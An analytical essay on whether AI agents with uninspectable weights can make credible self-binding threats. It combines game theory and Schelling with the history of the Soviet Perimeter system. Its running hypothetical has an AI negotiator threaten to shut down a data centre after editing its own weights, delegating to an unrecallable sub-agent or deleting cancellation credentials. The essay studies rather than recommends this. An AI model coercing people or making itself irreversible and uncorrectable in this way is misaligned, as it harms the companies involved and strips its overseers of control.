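# Self-binding commitments by AI agents whose weights others cannot inspect

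## Self-binding, threats and what other agents can see

A self-binding commitment, or binding, is a change that an agent makes to itself or its situation so that it will later do something it would otherwise avoid. Suppose two AI agents are negotiating for two companies that share a data centre. One agent, the claimant, tells the other, the target, that it has rewritten its own weights (the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour) and will shut down the whole site unless its company gets the disputed machines by midnight. It adds that it can no longer decide otherwise. A shutdown would hurt both companies far more than the machines are worth to either. The target cannot look inside the claimant, so the message is its only evidence.

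Economists and strategists worked out much of the relevant theory in the 1950s and 1960s, with house buyers, trade unions and nuclear powers in mind. They faced broadly the same problem, which was how to judge an opponent's claim to have made it impossible for himself to back down. An AI agent may have new ways to bind itself, but it is less clear that it has new ways to show others it has done so.

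### Why giving up options can help

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer can gain by making some of his own options worse. In his example, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house, but the seller knows he would pay up to $20,000. Saying he will go no higher than $16,000 achieves little, because both know he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $16,500 would now cost him $21,500, more than the house is worth to him, so he would rather walk away. If the seller sees the bet and would still rather sell at $16,000 than not sell, his best option is to accept $16,000. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school and then watched it at work through five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

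The 1956 essay also has a driver who speeds up until he cannot stop, so the other driver has to yield once he realises this. Later accounts usually prefer a more theatrical version, set in the game of chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Collins's *Strategic moves and commitment* explains that the game has two equilibria in which neither driver randomises: the first goes straight and the second swerves, or the reverse. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by departing alone.) The game itself does not determine which of the two occurs. A driver who removes his steering wheel selects the one in which he goes straight, because the other driver now faces a car that cannot turn. Schelling's 1956 driver keeps his wheel, and Brewminate (2025), a history website, credits the image of throwing it out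 of the window to the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn.

Throwing the steering wheel out of the car works only if the other driver sees it. If he does not, he may keep going in the hope that his opponent will swerve, and the two will collide. The first driver has then given up his ability to swerve and gained nothing. Schelling calls such a device a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it, and Collins likewise says that a commitment has to be observable and irreversible. When an AI agent claims to have bound itself but others cannot inspect its weights, they can hear the claim but cannot check it, as if a driver had shouted in the dark that his wheel was gone.

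### Threats, promises and cheap talk

Some threats need no binding. A country that threatens to fight if invaded is only describing what it would want to do anyway. Schelling is mainly interested in threats of acts that the threatener would have no incentive to perform, before the event or after, such as calling a ruinous strike over a few cents an hour. The shutdown is a threat of this kind. The threatener still has a reason to bind himself to the act, because the threat can get him what he wants, and if it does, he never has to carry it out.

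Deterrence means threatening a target to stop it from doing something; coercion means threatening it to make it give something up or do something it would not otherwise do. "Touch our machines and I shut the site down" would be deterrence, and the demand for machines by midnight is coercion. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely while the target does nothing, but a coercive threat needs a deadline, and complying with it means giving in where others can see.

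A promise is a commitment to the other party, who can release the promiser from it. Schelling illustrates the value of promises with a corporation's legal right to be sued, without which it would find it hard to borrow. A threat works only if its target cannot release the threatener from it. Coercion often needs both a threat and a promise. Before handing over the machines, the target must believe that the claimant will then leave the site running and will not return next week with another demand. A binding that covers only the shutdown gives the target no assurance against that second demand.

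The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems defines credibility as whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says. A one-off threat normally fails this test, which game theorists check by reasoning backwards from the last move. Once the target has refused, the claimant can either shut the site down and suffer for it or drop the matter. It prefers to drop the matter, and the target foresees this and refuses. The agenda notes that the conclusion changes if the claimant can convince the target that it has removed the option of backing down or made that option worse for itself. Such a commitment doesn't affect the target's decision unless the target believes it has been made.

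Cheap talk is a message that takes no sacrifice to send, binds no one and cannot be checked. It can still be useful between parties who want the same thing, since two people who hope to meet have no reason to lie about the place. But a claimant and its target want different things. Suppose the target would lose 10 by giving up the machines and 100 in a shutdown. If *q* is the probability that the claimant really will shut the site down after a refusal, the target loses 100*q* on average by refusing, so it does better to give in once *q* exceeds one tenth. The claimant sends its message to raise *q*. But a claimant that had not bound itself would gain just as much from sending the same message, so a target that understands the situation learns nothing from it and keeps its prior, the probability it assigned to the claimant being bound before it saw any evidence. As Schelling writes in *The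 Art of Commitment*, "Saying so, unfortunately, does not make it true". If the target already thought that more than one agent in ten was bound, though, it would give in on the message alone, and bluffers, who claim a binding they do not have, would get the machines too.

### How an AI could bind itself, and what people do instead

The claimant says that it edited its weights. It could do this by training itself further until it prefers to carry out the threat, or by altering whatever part of the system represents its goals. The agenda of the Effective Altruism Foundation also describes a defensive use for such an edit, called a surrogate goal. A likely target adopts an additional goal that it does not really care about and that is slightly easier to threaten, so that a threatener targets that goal instead. This too works only if the threatener believes that the target will act on the new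 goal.

An agent could also bind itself without changing its own weights. It could hand the decision to a sub-agent built to carry out the threat and give up the power to recall it. It could train the next version of itself with the binding in place and arrange for that version to take over before the deadline. Or it could destroy its alternatives, for instance by scheduling the shutdown and deleting the only credentials that can cancel it. Destroying alternatives is the old tactic of burning the bridge behind one's own army, and Schelling describes American commitments overseas as a process of "surrendering and destroying options" that the government might otherwise find too attractive in an emergency. The target cannot see an edit to the agent's weights, but its engineers may be able to test the machine whose credentials were deleted.

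Somebody else may be able to undo the change. In the house example, the third party can release the buyer from the bet. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to do so, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet has then only moved the negotiation to another person. Anyone who holds a backup of the claimant's old weights is in a similar position. If the claimant's developer keeps one, the target can write to the developer, who does not want to lose a data centre and can restore the old version before midnight. Schelling adds that once a threat has failed to move the target, both sides have an interest in undoing the commitment, so the developer might welcome the request. The claimant can say that no backup exists, but that is hard to prove, since copying a file does not change the original.

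A person cannot rewrite his preferences overnight, and Schelling found it remarkable that persons and nations have no simple, universal way to take on commitments of this sort. But they have many substitutes. A buyer can send an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. An insurance company threatens to sue more convincingly than a motorist does, because it has a reputation to maintain for later accidents. A union that bargains with many plants can stake its reputation on holding firm in one of them.

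Anger can also lead people to act against their own material interest. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. People typically refuse unfair splits anyway, which the Effective Altruism Foundation treats as equivalent to carrying out a costly threat in a one-off encounter. The anger behind such refusals is often visible, so others can take it into account beforehand. In Schelling's example, a man at the door says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and he is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

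So the claim that humans lack this kind of commitment is true only in the narrow sense that they can't bind themselves to whatever they choose at short notice. The bindings they do have usually rest on something others can observe, such as a mandate, a track record or a flushed face. According to the agenda, AI agents have no evolved counterpart to credible signs of anger. A language model can produce angry sentences, but it can do so whether or not it would carry out a threat, so they don't make the threat credible. Its reputation may not help much either if the binding is an edit to its weights, because a record earned with the old weights is weak evidence about an agent with new ones.

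### What the target cannot check

A target that takes the message seriously has to ask whether the claimant made the change, what the change makes it do, and whether the change will last until midnight. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions may be of little use for the others.

A claimant may be bluffing and never have made the change. A comparison of the weights before and after could prove that it did, as could attestation, a signed statement from trusted hardware about which program or weights it is running. Neither would show what the new weights do. A claimant may have retrained itself in good faith and be wrong about the result. The new agent might shut the site down in every rehearsal but hesitate at midnight, or shut it down even though the target has complied. What a program computes can also differ from what happens in the world. The Effective Altruism Foundation gives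 the toy case of two robots that play a game by pressing buttons, where a player who has read the other's code still does not know that the code's output controls the finger.

Even when a claimant is honest and competent, the change it claims to have made may not last. Schelling writes that nations have bluffed, but have also made threats sincerely and then changed their minds "when the chips were down". An AI agent could change course through further training, new instructions, an operator's override or a restored backup. It could also have left itself a way out that nobody has noticed.

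Even if the claimant hands over its weights, the target cannot look up the conditions under which the agent will give in. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large language model, which training has adjusted gradually until the outputs were good. Together with the input and the surrounding software, they determine what the network computes, but none of them is a rule such as "never back down". The target can run the network on invented situations and observe what it does, which gives evidence about those situations. However, the situation the target cares about includes a real refusal, a real deadline and everything the claimant will have seen by then. The claimant may also behave differently if it can tell a test from the real situation. An agent can therefore be opaque because others cannot read its weights, or because they can read them and still cannot tell what it will do.

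Leskelä argues in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that being able to interpret an agent's decisions does not seem to mean that one can simulate or verify them in a particular bargaining situation, especially when the two agents differ in ability or have reason to deceive each other. She compares the task to reading brains. No human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its neurons, and researchers still struggle to reproduce the behaviour of a nematode worm even though they have the full wiring diagram of its 302 neurons. The comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty, because a model's weights include the connection strengths that a wiring diagram leaves out, and anyone with the weights and the right software can run the model. But running an agent only samples its behaviour, so it may not show what the agent will do on the one occasion that a threat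 concerns.

### Whether opaque AI systems would commit less credibly than people

Early writing on AI safety often assumed that advanced AI systems would be good at commitment, and pictured them as compact, elegant minds that could read one another's source code. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, which the Effective Altruism Foundation reproduces, a program in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it will cooperate even if they play only once. In a piece whose latest references date from 2020, Leskelä, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks this picture fits badly with how developers now build AI. They train large systems in complex environments and understand little of what results. If the most capable systems turn out as messy as human brains, she argues,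 they may be no better at reading each other than people are.

They could even do worse than people. Humans share an evolutionary history and have strong adaptations for living together, including ways of showing and detecting intentions. AI systems trained by different developers using different methods would lack this common ground, and she expects them to vary much more than humans do. This is a conjecture, and it depends on the systems being different. She acknowledges that agents that share modules or are copies of one another may understand each other rather well, so the argument is weaker where claimant and target run on the same underlying model. Language models also learn from human writing and may pick up human bargaining habits from it, although a habit that a model can imitate at will is poor evidence of intent.

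Her main reason for thinking the handicap may pass is that very capable agents could come to understand the foundations of intelligence better than human researchers do and redesign themselves to be readable. Their motive would be that readable agents can make bargains that opaque ones cannot. Early AI systems would then be bad at making commitments despite their other abilities, but their successors would be good at it. She also sees a problem with this argument: before making itself transparent, an agent could have changed something in its surroundings that no inspection of the agent would reveal. Modular designs, in which others could examine each part separately, do not persuade her, because a capable agent could use a trustworthy-looking part deceptively. Interpretability tools may improve. She leaves open a question she considers fundamental, which is how much effort it takes to hide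 one's intentions carefully compared with the effort needed to detect the hiding.

The substitutes humans use carry over to AI agents only in part. Leskelä thinks a delegate as complex as its principal is about as hard to read. One could train a delegate for a single negotiation while observers watch, but carrying out the threat afterwards would probably again require a more general agent. Reputation is less informative when stakes rise over time, because most agents would want to be honest while little is at risk, whatever they intend to do later. The largest conflicts may also leave few future dealings in which a reputation would help. She also considers arbitrators, more powerful systems that would vouch for weaker ones, but mainly doubts that the bargains they made possible would cover their cost.

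She finds that threats face a further obstacle, because most ways of proving one's intentions require the other side to inspect, test or at least listen. A trading partner has reason to do this, but the target of a threat has little, since verifying the binding would help the claimant coerce it. Schelling had already noticed that a threatened party can protect itself by being unavailable for messages, but he warned that this helps only before the other side has committed itself. Once the threat is in place, "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town". A target's refusal to verify may thus discourage a claimant that has not yet bound itself, but may lead to disaster if the claimant is already bound.

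Leskelä makes an exception for what she calls the dumber mechanisms, automatic devices so simple that an outsider can see how they work. They are well suited to destructive threats but not to complicated trade agreements. In the data centre, a timer wired to the main breaker would be better evidence of a commitment than any set of weights, because the target's engineers could examine it. But the timer would also go off if someone had set the clock wrong, and the engineers still wouldn't know whether the agent that installed it had kept a second switch.

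## A one-time threat backed by a binding nobody can observe

The target's engineers can inspect a timer on the main breaker, but they can't inspect an edit to the claimant's weights. A small game shows how much such an edit helps the claimant when the two agents meet only once. The claimant decides in private whether to bind itself, then demands the machines and says that it is bound. The target sees only this message and either yields or resists. If it resists, a bound claimant shuts the site down and an unbound one backs down.

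The machines are worth 10 to either side, and a shutdown reduces the target's payoff by 100 and the claimant's by 50. The table lists the claimant's payoff first.

| | Target yields | Target resists |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant has bound itself | 10, −10 | −50, −100 |
| Claimant has not bound itself | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

The target has the same stakes as in the earlier example, so it again yields only if *q*, the probability of a real binding, is above 10%. At exactly 10%, it does equally well either way. The threshold is the loss from complying divided by the loss from the threatened act, here 10/100. It would fall to 5% if the claimant asked for half as many machines, and rise to 50% if it asked for machines worth 50.

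If the target could see whether the claimant was bound, it would give up 10 to a bound claimant rather than lose 100, and it would refuse an unbound one. The claimant would therefore bind itself, gaining 10 instead of nothing.

### Why the claim carries no information

Let *r* be the probability that the target resists. An unbound claimant gets 10 if the target yields and 0 if it resists, for an average of 10 − 10*r*. A bound claimant gets 10 or −50, for an average of 10 − 60*r*. Both averages fall as *r* rises, so both kinds of claimant will send whichever message makes resistance least likely.

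Suppose the target always resisted claimants that kept silent, but yielded nine times in ten to those that said "I am bound". An unbound claimant would get 9 by lying instead of 0 by keeping silent, and a bound claimant would get 4 by telling the truth instead of −50. Both would therefore say they are bound, and the target couldn't use the message to tell them apart. If three in a hundred claimants really are bound, the target still faces a 3% chance of a shutdown after hearing the message, and it should resist. A more detailed message doesn't help, because an agent that can describe a real training run in detail can also describe one that never took place.

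Binding itself would not be worthwhile even if the claimant could prove it had done so by publicly destroying something of its own. Suppose the target yielded to any claimant that made such a sacrifice. A bluffer would sacrifice up to 10, since it stands to win 10. A bound claimant would sacrifice up to 60, since it would win 10 instead of losing 50. A sacrifice of 11 would therefore prove that a claimant was bound, but would leave it with −1, and an agent that foresaw this would not have bound itself in the first place. To be worth sending, a signal must require a smaller sacrifice from a bound agent than from a bluffer, as a genuine attestation might.

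### Two kinds of equilibrium

A hidden binding lowers the claimant's average payoff from 10 − 10*r* to 10 − 60*r*, a loss of 50 times the probability of resistance. If the target is certain to yield, binding makes no difference. Game theorists say that not binding weakly dominates binding, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better. The target cannot react to a binding it does not see, so the binding's only effect is to lower the claimant's payoff when the target resists.

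If the target resists with any positive probability, the claimant does strictly better by staying unbound, so *q* is zero. A target that understands this always resists. In this no-binding equilibrium, the threat fails and both sides get 0.

Now suppose the target never resists. The claimant gets 10 whether or not it binds, so any probability of binding is equally good for it. The target is right to yield only if that probability is at least 10%. Every such probability gives an equilibrium in which the claimant gains 10 and never has to shut anything down. The game has no other equilibria.

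In the equilibria where the target yields, if many claimants make such demands, one agent's hidden binding does not affect how the target treats that agent. It only helps keep the average rate of binding above one tenth, which benefits every claimant, including those who bluff. Each claimant would therefore do just as well leaving the binding to the others.

### What a 1% chance of resistance does

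A target may resist for reasons unrelated to its estimate of *q*. It may miss the message, run into a software fault, or follow a standing rule against giving in to threats. If the chance of this is 1%, a bound claimant averages 9.4 and an unbound one 9.9. Because binding now lowers the average by 0.5, claimants stop doing it, *q* falls below one tenth, and the target has good reason to resist. Once the target resists every time, a bound claimant loses the full 50.

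Even if resistance never occurred, a small loss from binding would undo the yielding equilibria. Retraining takes computing time, and if this lowers the claimant's payoff by 0.01, the claimant does better without a binding that brings it nothing.

Trembling-hand perfection tests for this kind of fragility. Suppose each player occasionally slips, so that every available action has some tiny probability of being taken. An equilibrium passes if, for some pattern of slips, each player's strategy remains its best choice as the probability of slips shrinks to zero. The yielding equilibria fail because any chance that the target resists by accident makes it strictly better for the claimant not to bind. The no-binding equilibrium passes. If one claimant in a thousand bound itself by accident, the target would expect to lose 0.1 by resisting and 10 by yielding, so it would still resist.

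The test counts even very small payoff differences, which real agents may ignore. If the target resists once in 10,000 demands, a hidden binding lowers its owner's payoff by 0.005 on average, and an agent that had already bound itself would have little reason to undo it. A population of agents could stay close to a yielding equilibrium for a long time, though their incentives would not keep them there.

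### The same numbers for deterrence

In the deterrent version, the claimant already has the machines and threatens to shut down the site if the target takes them. If the target leaves them alone, both get 0. If the target takes them from an unbound claimant, the target gains 10 and the claimant loses 10. If the target takes them from a bound claimant, the claimant also shuts down the site, so the target ends with 10 − 100 = −90 and the claimant with −10 − 50 = −60.

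If the target takes the machines, it gets 10(1 − *q*) − 90*q* = 10 − 100*q* on average, so it holds back only if *q* is above one tenth, as before. If it takes them with probability *r*, a hidden binding again lowers the claimant's expected payoff by 50*r*. The game is formally the same with the zero point moved, so both kinds of equilibrium reappear and the same slip eliminates the yielding kind.

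But the claimant loses its machines when deterrence fails, whereas everyone keeps what they had when coercion fails. An agent that cannot show its binding is therefore worse off as a defender than as an extortionist. Deterrence also has no midnight deadline. If the chance of a challenge is 1% each month, the chance of at least one in a year is about 11%, and being bound for the whole year means an average loss of 5.7, more than half of what the machines are worth.

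It is also harder to tell whether a deterrent worked. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* uses the Cold War as its case. The United States would hardly have been rational to destroy the world after a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, but by persuading the Soviet Union that it was willing to, it "perhaps" prevented one. The "perhaps" is needed because a target that holds back may never have wanted to attack. In the terms of the game, an American president who had privately bound himself to retaliate would not have made the Soviet Union any more cautious, because deterrence depended on what the Soviet Union believed.

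### Hidden contracts with delegates

Economists have studied a closely related problem called strategic delegation. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* says that a delegate with irreversible instructions can be seen as a device that commits the player who sent him. An agent that edits itself is, in a sense, acting as its own delegate. Much of the early work on delegation assumed that the other side could read the delegate's contract.

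Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract can still serve as a commitment when the other side cannot see it. He argued that such a contract cannot change the outcomes of Nash equilibria (the kind of equilibrium used so far) if two conditions hold. Everyone must know that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of managing the delegate, and the delegate must have the same preferences over income and effort as the person who hires him. Katz thought that these conditions typically fail. When they do, terms meant only to motivate the delegate or share risk with him may also commit him.

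The threat game fits his negative result closely. Without the option of binding, the game still has an equilibrium in which the claimant plans to shut the site down after a refusal and the target yields. Reasoning backwards from the last move rules this out. A hidden binding leads to the same two outcomes, yielding and failed threats, but backward reasoning no longer eliminates yielding because a bound claimant has no last move to reconsider. Eliminating it now requires allowing for the possibility of a slip.

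*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) presents a related result from computer science that doesn't involve delegates. It considers a player who can commit, but whose strategies are divided into groups, and the opponent cannot tell apart strategies in the same group. If all the strategies are in one group, the only stable outcomes are the Nash equilibria of the game without commitment. The paper selects the equilibrium that is best for the committing player, which in the threat game would be a yielding equilibrium. That choice is hard to defend here because it takes so little to upset that equilibrium.

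*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) makes a more serious case that hidden contracts matter. It studies situations that Katz's model left out, in which the other side can see that a delegate has been hired but not on what terms. Its example is an ultimatum game in which the proposer offers the responder either $1 or $5 out of $6. A responder who plays for himself accepts $1, so he gets $1. He can instead pay a delegate to play for him, under one of two contracts. A tough contract rewards the delegate for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one, and a weak contract rewards him for accepting either. If the proposer thinks the contract is tough with probability *t*, a low offer earns the proposer 5(1 − *t*) on average and a high offer earns him 1, so he makes the high offer once *t* is above four fifths.

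This example, too, has equilibria of both kinds. In some, the responder plays for himself and gets $1. In others, he hires a delegate, the contract is tough at least four times in five, and the proposer offers $5. Koçkesen and Ok find the second kind more reasonable. They argue that nobody would pay for a delegate and then give him the weak contract, because that leaves the responder worse off than playing for himself. A proposer who unexpectedly meets a delegate should therefore conclude that the contract is tough. They prove a general version for a large class of games in which players move in turn and see each other's moves. In these games, a player will delegate and gain by it if the hiring is visible and cheap enough and the original game has a suitable equilibrium that he prefers.

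An AI claimant could try the same thing by openly handing the negotiation to a newly trained version of itself. The target would then ask why anyone would pay for the handover. But the claimant could hand over to an unbound version and count on the target to reason this way. An unbound version does as well as a bound one if the target yields, and 50 better if it resists. Koçkesen and Ok acknowledge the corresponding weakness in their own example, where the delegation equilibria do not survive the repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies. They add that the equilibria do survive if there is any chance that the other side will see the contract.

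They also report that all the equilibria in their example are trembling-hand perfect, which seems to conflict with the result for the threat game. The results differ because the delegate makes his own choices and can make mistakes too. If a delegate with the weak contract is slightly more likely to turn down $5 by mistake, the tough contract becomes the better one to give. When a claimant has bound itself to a fixed response, nobody is left to make such a mistake, so nothing offsets the disadvantage of being bound.

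This may be one reason to separate two ways of controlling a delegate. In incentive delegation the delegate's pay depends on the outcome, while in instructive delegation the delegate receives a strategy to follow. Retraining an agent until it prefers to carry out a threat is closer to incentive delegation, and installing a fixed rule is closer to instructive delegation. In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) describe situations in which unseen delegation benefits a player who could have played for himself. They find that the benefit depends on the type of delegation, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation. In *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011) summarise the result as restoring the value of delegation when there is a positive probability that others observe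 the contract accurately.

People may not draw the inference that Koçkesen and Ok recommend. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) found in a laboratory ultimatum game that unobserved delegation by the responder reduced the responder's share. Proposers thought the delegate was more willing to accept a low offer. This is one experiment with human players, and AI agents might reason differently, but it suggests that a claimant who sends an unreadable delegate could easily look weaker. Even credible commitments may be used less than theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, an experiment with such commitments, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) found that responders exploited the chance to commit in advance, but less than predicted.

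### Contracts that can be rewritten, and promises

All of this assumes that the binding stays in place after a refusal. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, point out that a contract works as a threat only if it prescribes an act its own parties would rather not carry out when the time comes. If they can rewrite the contract without friction at that moment, they will, and it has no strategic effect, whether or not the other side could read it. The same is true of a claimant whose developer can restore the old weights, since together they save 50 by calling off the shutdown.

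A commitment can survive even if the contract behind it can be rewritten, because the parties to the contract may fail to agree on a change. Gerratana and Koçkesen consider a third party who cannot see what the opponent did and so cannot tell whether a proposed change is in his interest. He may turn down a change that would have helped both parties. This is enough for a hidden, rewritable contract to support the outcome the responder wants in their ultimatum game, but not in a second game where the players want to coordinate but disagree about which outcome to coordinate on. A claimant that gave its cancellation key to someone who could not see the negotiation might therefore stay bound, but the arrangement would help only if the target knew about it.

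Coercion usually requires a promise as well as a threat, and a hidden ability to keep promises is also of little use. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) models a borrower who offers an interest rate to an investor and later either repays or lets a court take her assets. Her promise is more credible the more she has to lose, but the investor cannot see how much that is. Suppose four borrowers in five have large assets, and all of them offer 50%. The investor puts in 0.2, the borrowers with large assets repay, and the others default. A borrower who intends to repay could instead offer just under 20%. If the investor were sure of repayment, he would still put in nearly 0.2, and the borrower would earn about 0.16 instead of 0.10. A borrower who intends to default would gain nothing from the lower rate, because she never pays it, and would lose a little investment. The investor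 should therefore take the low offer as a sign that the borrower intends to repay, which gives such borrowers a reason to stop offering 50%.

Li shows that the only outcome to survive this reasoning treats every borrower as though she had the smallest assets. If the weaker borrower has assets of 0.1, the rate is about 9% and everyone's payoff is about 0.08, which is worse for both kinds of borrower than the arrangement that failed. The result concerns contracts in a single encounter, not threats, but it suggests that a claimant honestly resolved to leave the site running would get no more credit than the least reliable claimant the target can imagine if the target cannot observe that resolve. Li concludes that disclosure helps only if it raises the worst case, so an inspection that ruled out the least reliable agents would be more useful than one that certified the average.

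### When an unseen binding could still matter

The argument against hidden binding relies on several assumptions, and threats may work if any of these assumptions is false. One is that agents are bound only if they chose to be for the sake of the threat. A quirk of training, for instance, might leave enough agents bound to keep *q* above one tenth. Even then, an agent would gain nothing by binding itself in secret.

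Another assumption is that the target sees nothing at all. Suppose instead that it has some chance of learning for certain whether the claimant is bound. It resists a claimant it knows is unbound and yields to any other, except for a 1% risk that it resists anyway. Binding then becomes the better choice once the chance of learning is just above 5%, because an unbound claimant risks exposure. Letting others see may also have drawbacks. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), which studies agents that learn to make commitments, notes that commitments conditional on the other side's commitment require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, and that this may be impractical.

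The agents may also meet again, or the claimant may face other targets that hear what happened. The claimant loses 50 by carrying out the threat, as much as it gains from five successful demands, so carrying it out can be worthwhile if more than five later targets give in as a result. Those targets learn from the shutdown and may never find out whether a binding caused it.

Finally, the claimant may like carrying out the threat. If it valued a shutdown at 5 rather than -50, it would go ahead after a refusal without any binding, and a target that knew this would yield. An agent can't put itself in this position just by retraining itself to enjoy shutdowns, because it still counts a shutdown as a loss of 50 when it decides whether to retrain, and the target can't see the new preference any more than it could see a new rule.

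## The doomsday machine and an experiment on automated nuclear threats

In the last years of the Cold War, the Soviet Union had a secret system code-named Perimeter, which its commanders called the Dead Hand. It was meant to get Soviet missiles launched even if an American attack had killed the leaders who could order the launch. The system came close to being a binding commitment that outsiders could not observe. An American president who knew about it would have had one more reason not to attack, but Moscow did not tell Washington that it existed.

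Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* ridiculed this kind of secrecy in 1964. The film's Soviet Union has a doomsday machine that goes off automatically if the country comes under nuclear attack, and the Americans hear of it only when their own bombers are on the way. In an exchange quoted by Podvig (2006) in *Dr Strangelove meets reality*, Dr. Strangelove, the president's adviser, protests that "the whole point of a Doomsday Machine is lost" if it stays secret. The Soviet ambassador explains that the premier loves surprises and was going to announce the machine on Monday. The historian Smith (2009) notes in *the dead hand* that the real system became operational about twenty years after the film.

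Strangelove's complaint matches the analysis of hidden bindings. A secret machine can't make an attacker more cautious, but it can still go off. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it either made an elementary mistake or wanted the system for something other than deterring the United States.

### How Perimeter worked

In peacetime, Soviet missiles physically could not carry out a launch order. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that leaders who suspected an attack could send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order. The command also authorised a reserve command post to give the order itself under certain conditions. Because the preliminary command did not itself launch missiles, Podvig thinks the threshold for sending it was not prohibitively high.

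Once active, the system used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions. If they registered one, the system checked the communication links to the General Staff, the military high command. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reproduces a detailed description of this step. If the links still worked and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down, on the assumption that somebody was alive to order a counterattack. If the links were down, launch authority passed immediately to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, who might be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer.

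The order then had to reach missiles whose normal communications might no longer exist. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes rockets that carried radio transmitters. During a flight of about 30 minutes, they would pass over the missile fields and send launch signals to the missiles, bypassing the local crews.

Former insiders disagree about whether a person had to make the final decision. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, said in December 1992 that sensors would trigger the command rockets and nobody needed to push a button. His interview appears in a Pentagon-funded study by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. Nine months later, the missile specialist Viktor Surikov told the same interviewer that his team had designed an automatic trigger, but that the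 chief of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice (Hines, *Interview with Viktor M Surikov*, 1993). Another general, Andrian Danilevich, recalled that the Soviets had found sensor-triggered systems too dangerous and had stopped developing them. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents his testimony alongside that of several interviewees who said the trigger existed but was for use only in a crisis.

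In Blair's version, which is close to Korobushin's, a small team carried out certain mechanical procedures and everything else was automatic. But ABC News, in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, says the system that Valery Yarynich helped build returned the decision to officers underground. Podvig relies on Soviet documents and concludes that the command system never operated automatically, though he says nobody knows how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had. One document especially supports his conclusion. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee department for military industry, complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which he would hardly have done if he thought the country already had one.

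If Podvig is right, Perimeter delegated the launch decision without binding anyone, because the officer in the bunker could still have refused. But American warheads would already have struck his country, so he would have had less to lose by launching than the leaders who put him there.

### Who knew, and what they believed

American intelligence tracked a full test of the system on 13 November 1984 without recognising it. According to Blair, a command rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed a launch order from space to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew towards the Kamchatka peninsula. The Americans saw two long-range missiles leave the ground 40 minutes apart but could not see that the first had triggered the launch of the second.

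Korobushin told his American interviewer about the system eight years later, but the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, did not publish the interviews until 2009. The public had already learned of Perimeter on 8 October 1993, when the New York Times printed Blair's article. The Soviet Union had dissolved by then, so the public did not know about the machine during the Cold War.

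Even then, some American intelligence officials doubted Blair, and some analysts called the system unlikely but possible, according to a New York Times report carried the next day in The Roanoke Times (1993). Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, said his instinct was that the Russians "wouldn't do that", but other surprises made him wary of ruling it out. Stephen Meyer, an expert on the Russian military, found the account quite credible and said that many of the pieces had been known for some time, but not the link between them. So Americans may have assigned such a system a probability above zero before 1993, though nobody seems to have acted on it.

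The Soviet government could have offered better evidence than Blair, a researcher, but it would also have had a stronger motive to exaggerate. Podvig doubts that an official explanation of Soviet launch procedures would have persuaded the Americans, who had greeted the Soviet pledge of 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first with considerable scepticism. Strangelove objects that nobody told the world about the machine, but an announcement would also have had to be believable.

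When an interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set the system off, Korobushin answered, "The system is not on." It was to operate only in a crisis. Even an American government that knew everything about the design would have had to guess whether Soviet leaders had activated it that day, because they could do so with a coded message that satellites would not detect. Belyakov's proposal to switch on the automatic system at a moment of crisis "with a notification to the adversary" addressed part of this problem, but a government could send the notification without switching anything on.

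The United States' alert system was easier to advertise than Perimeter. Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who interviewed people who had worked on Perimeter, told KPBS (2009) that the country had kept aircraft in the sky 24 hours a day and had told the Soviets about them to deter a strike. An adversary can also check aircraft on patrol more easily than a switch in a bunker.

### A machine for restraining its owners

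The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's explanation that the Soviets kept silent because they were extremely secretive by habit and worried that the United States could disable the system if it knew about it. He thought the most interesting reason was that they had also built it "to deter themselves". WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Zheleznyakov, one of Thompson's sources, as saying the point was "to cool down all these hotheads".

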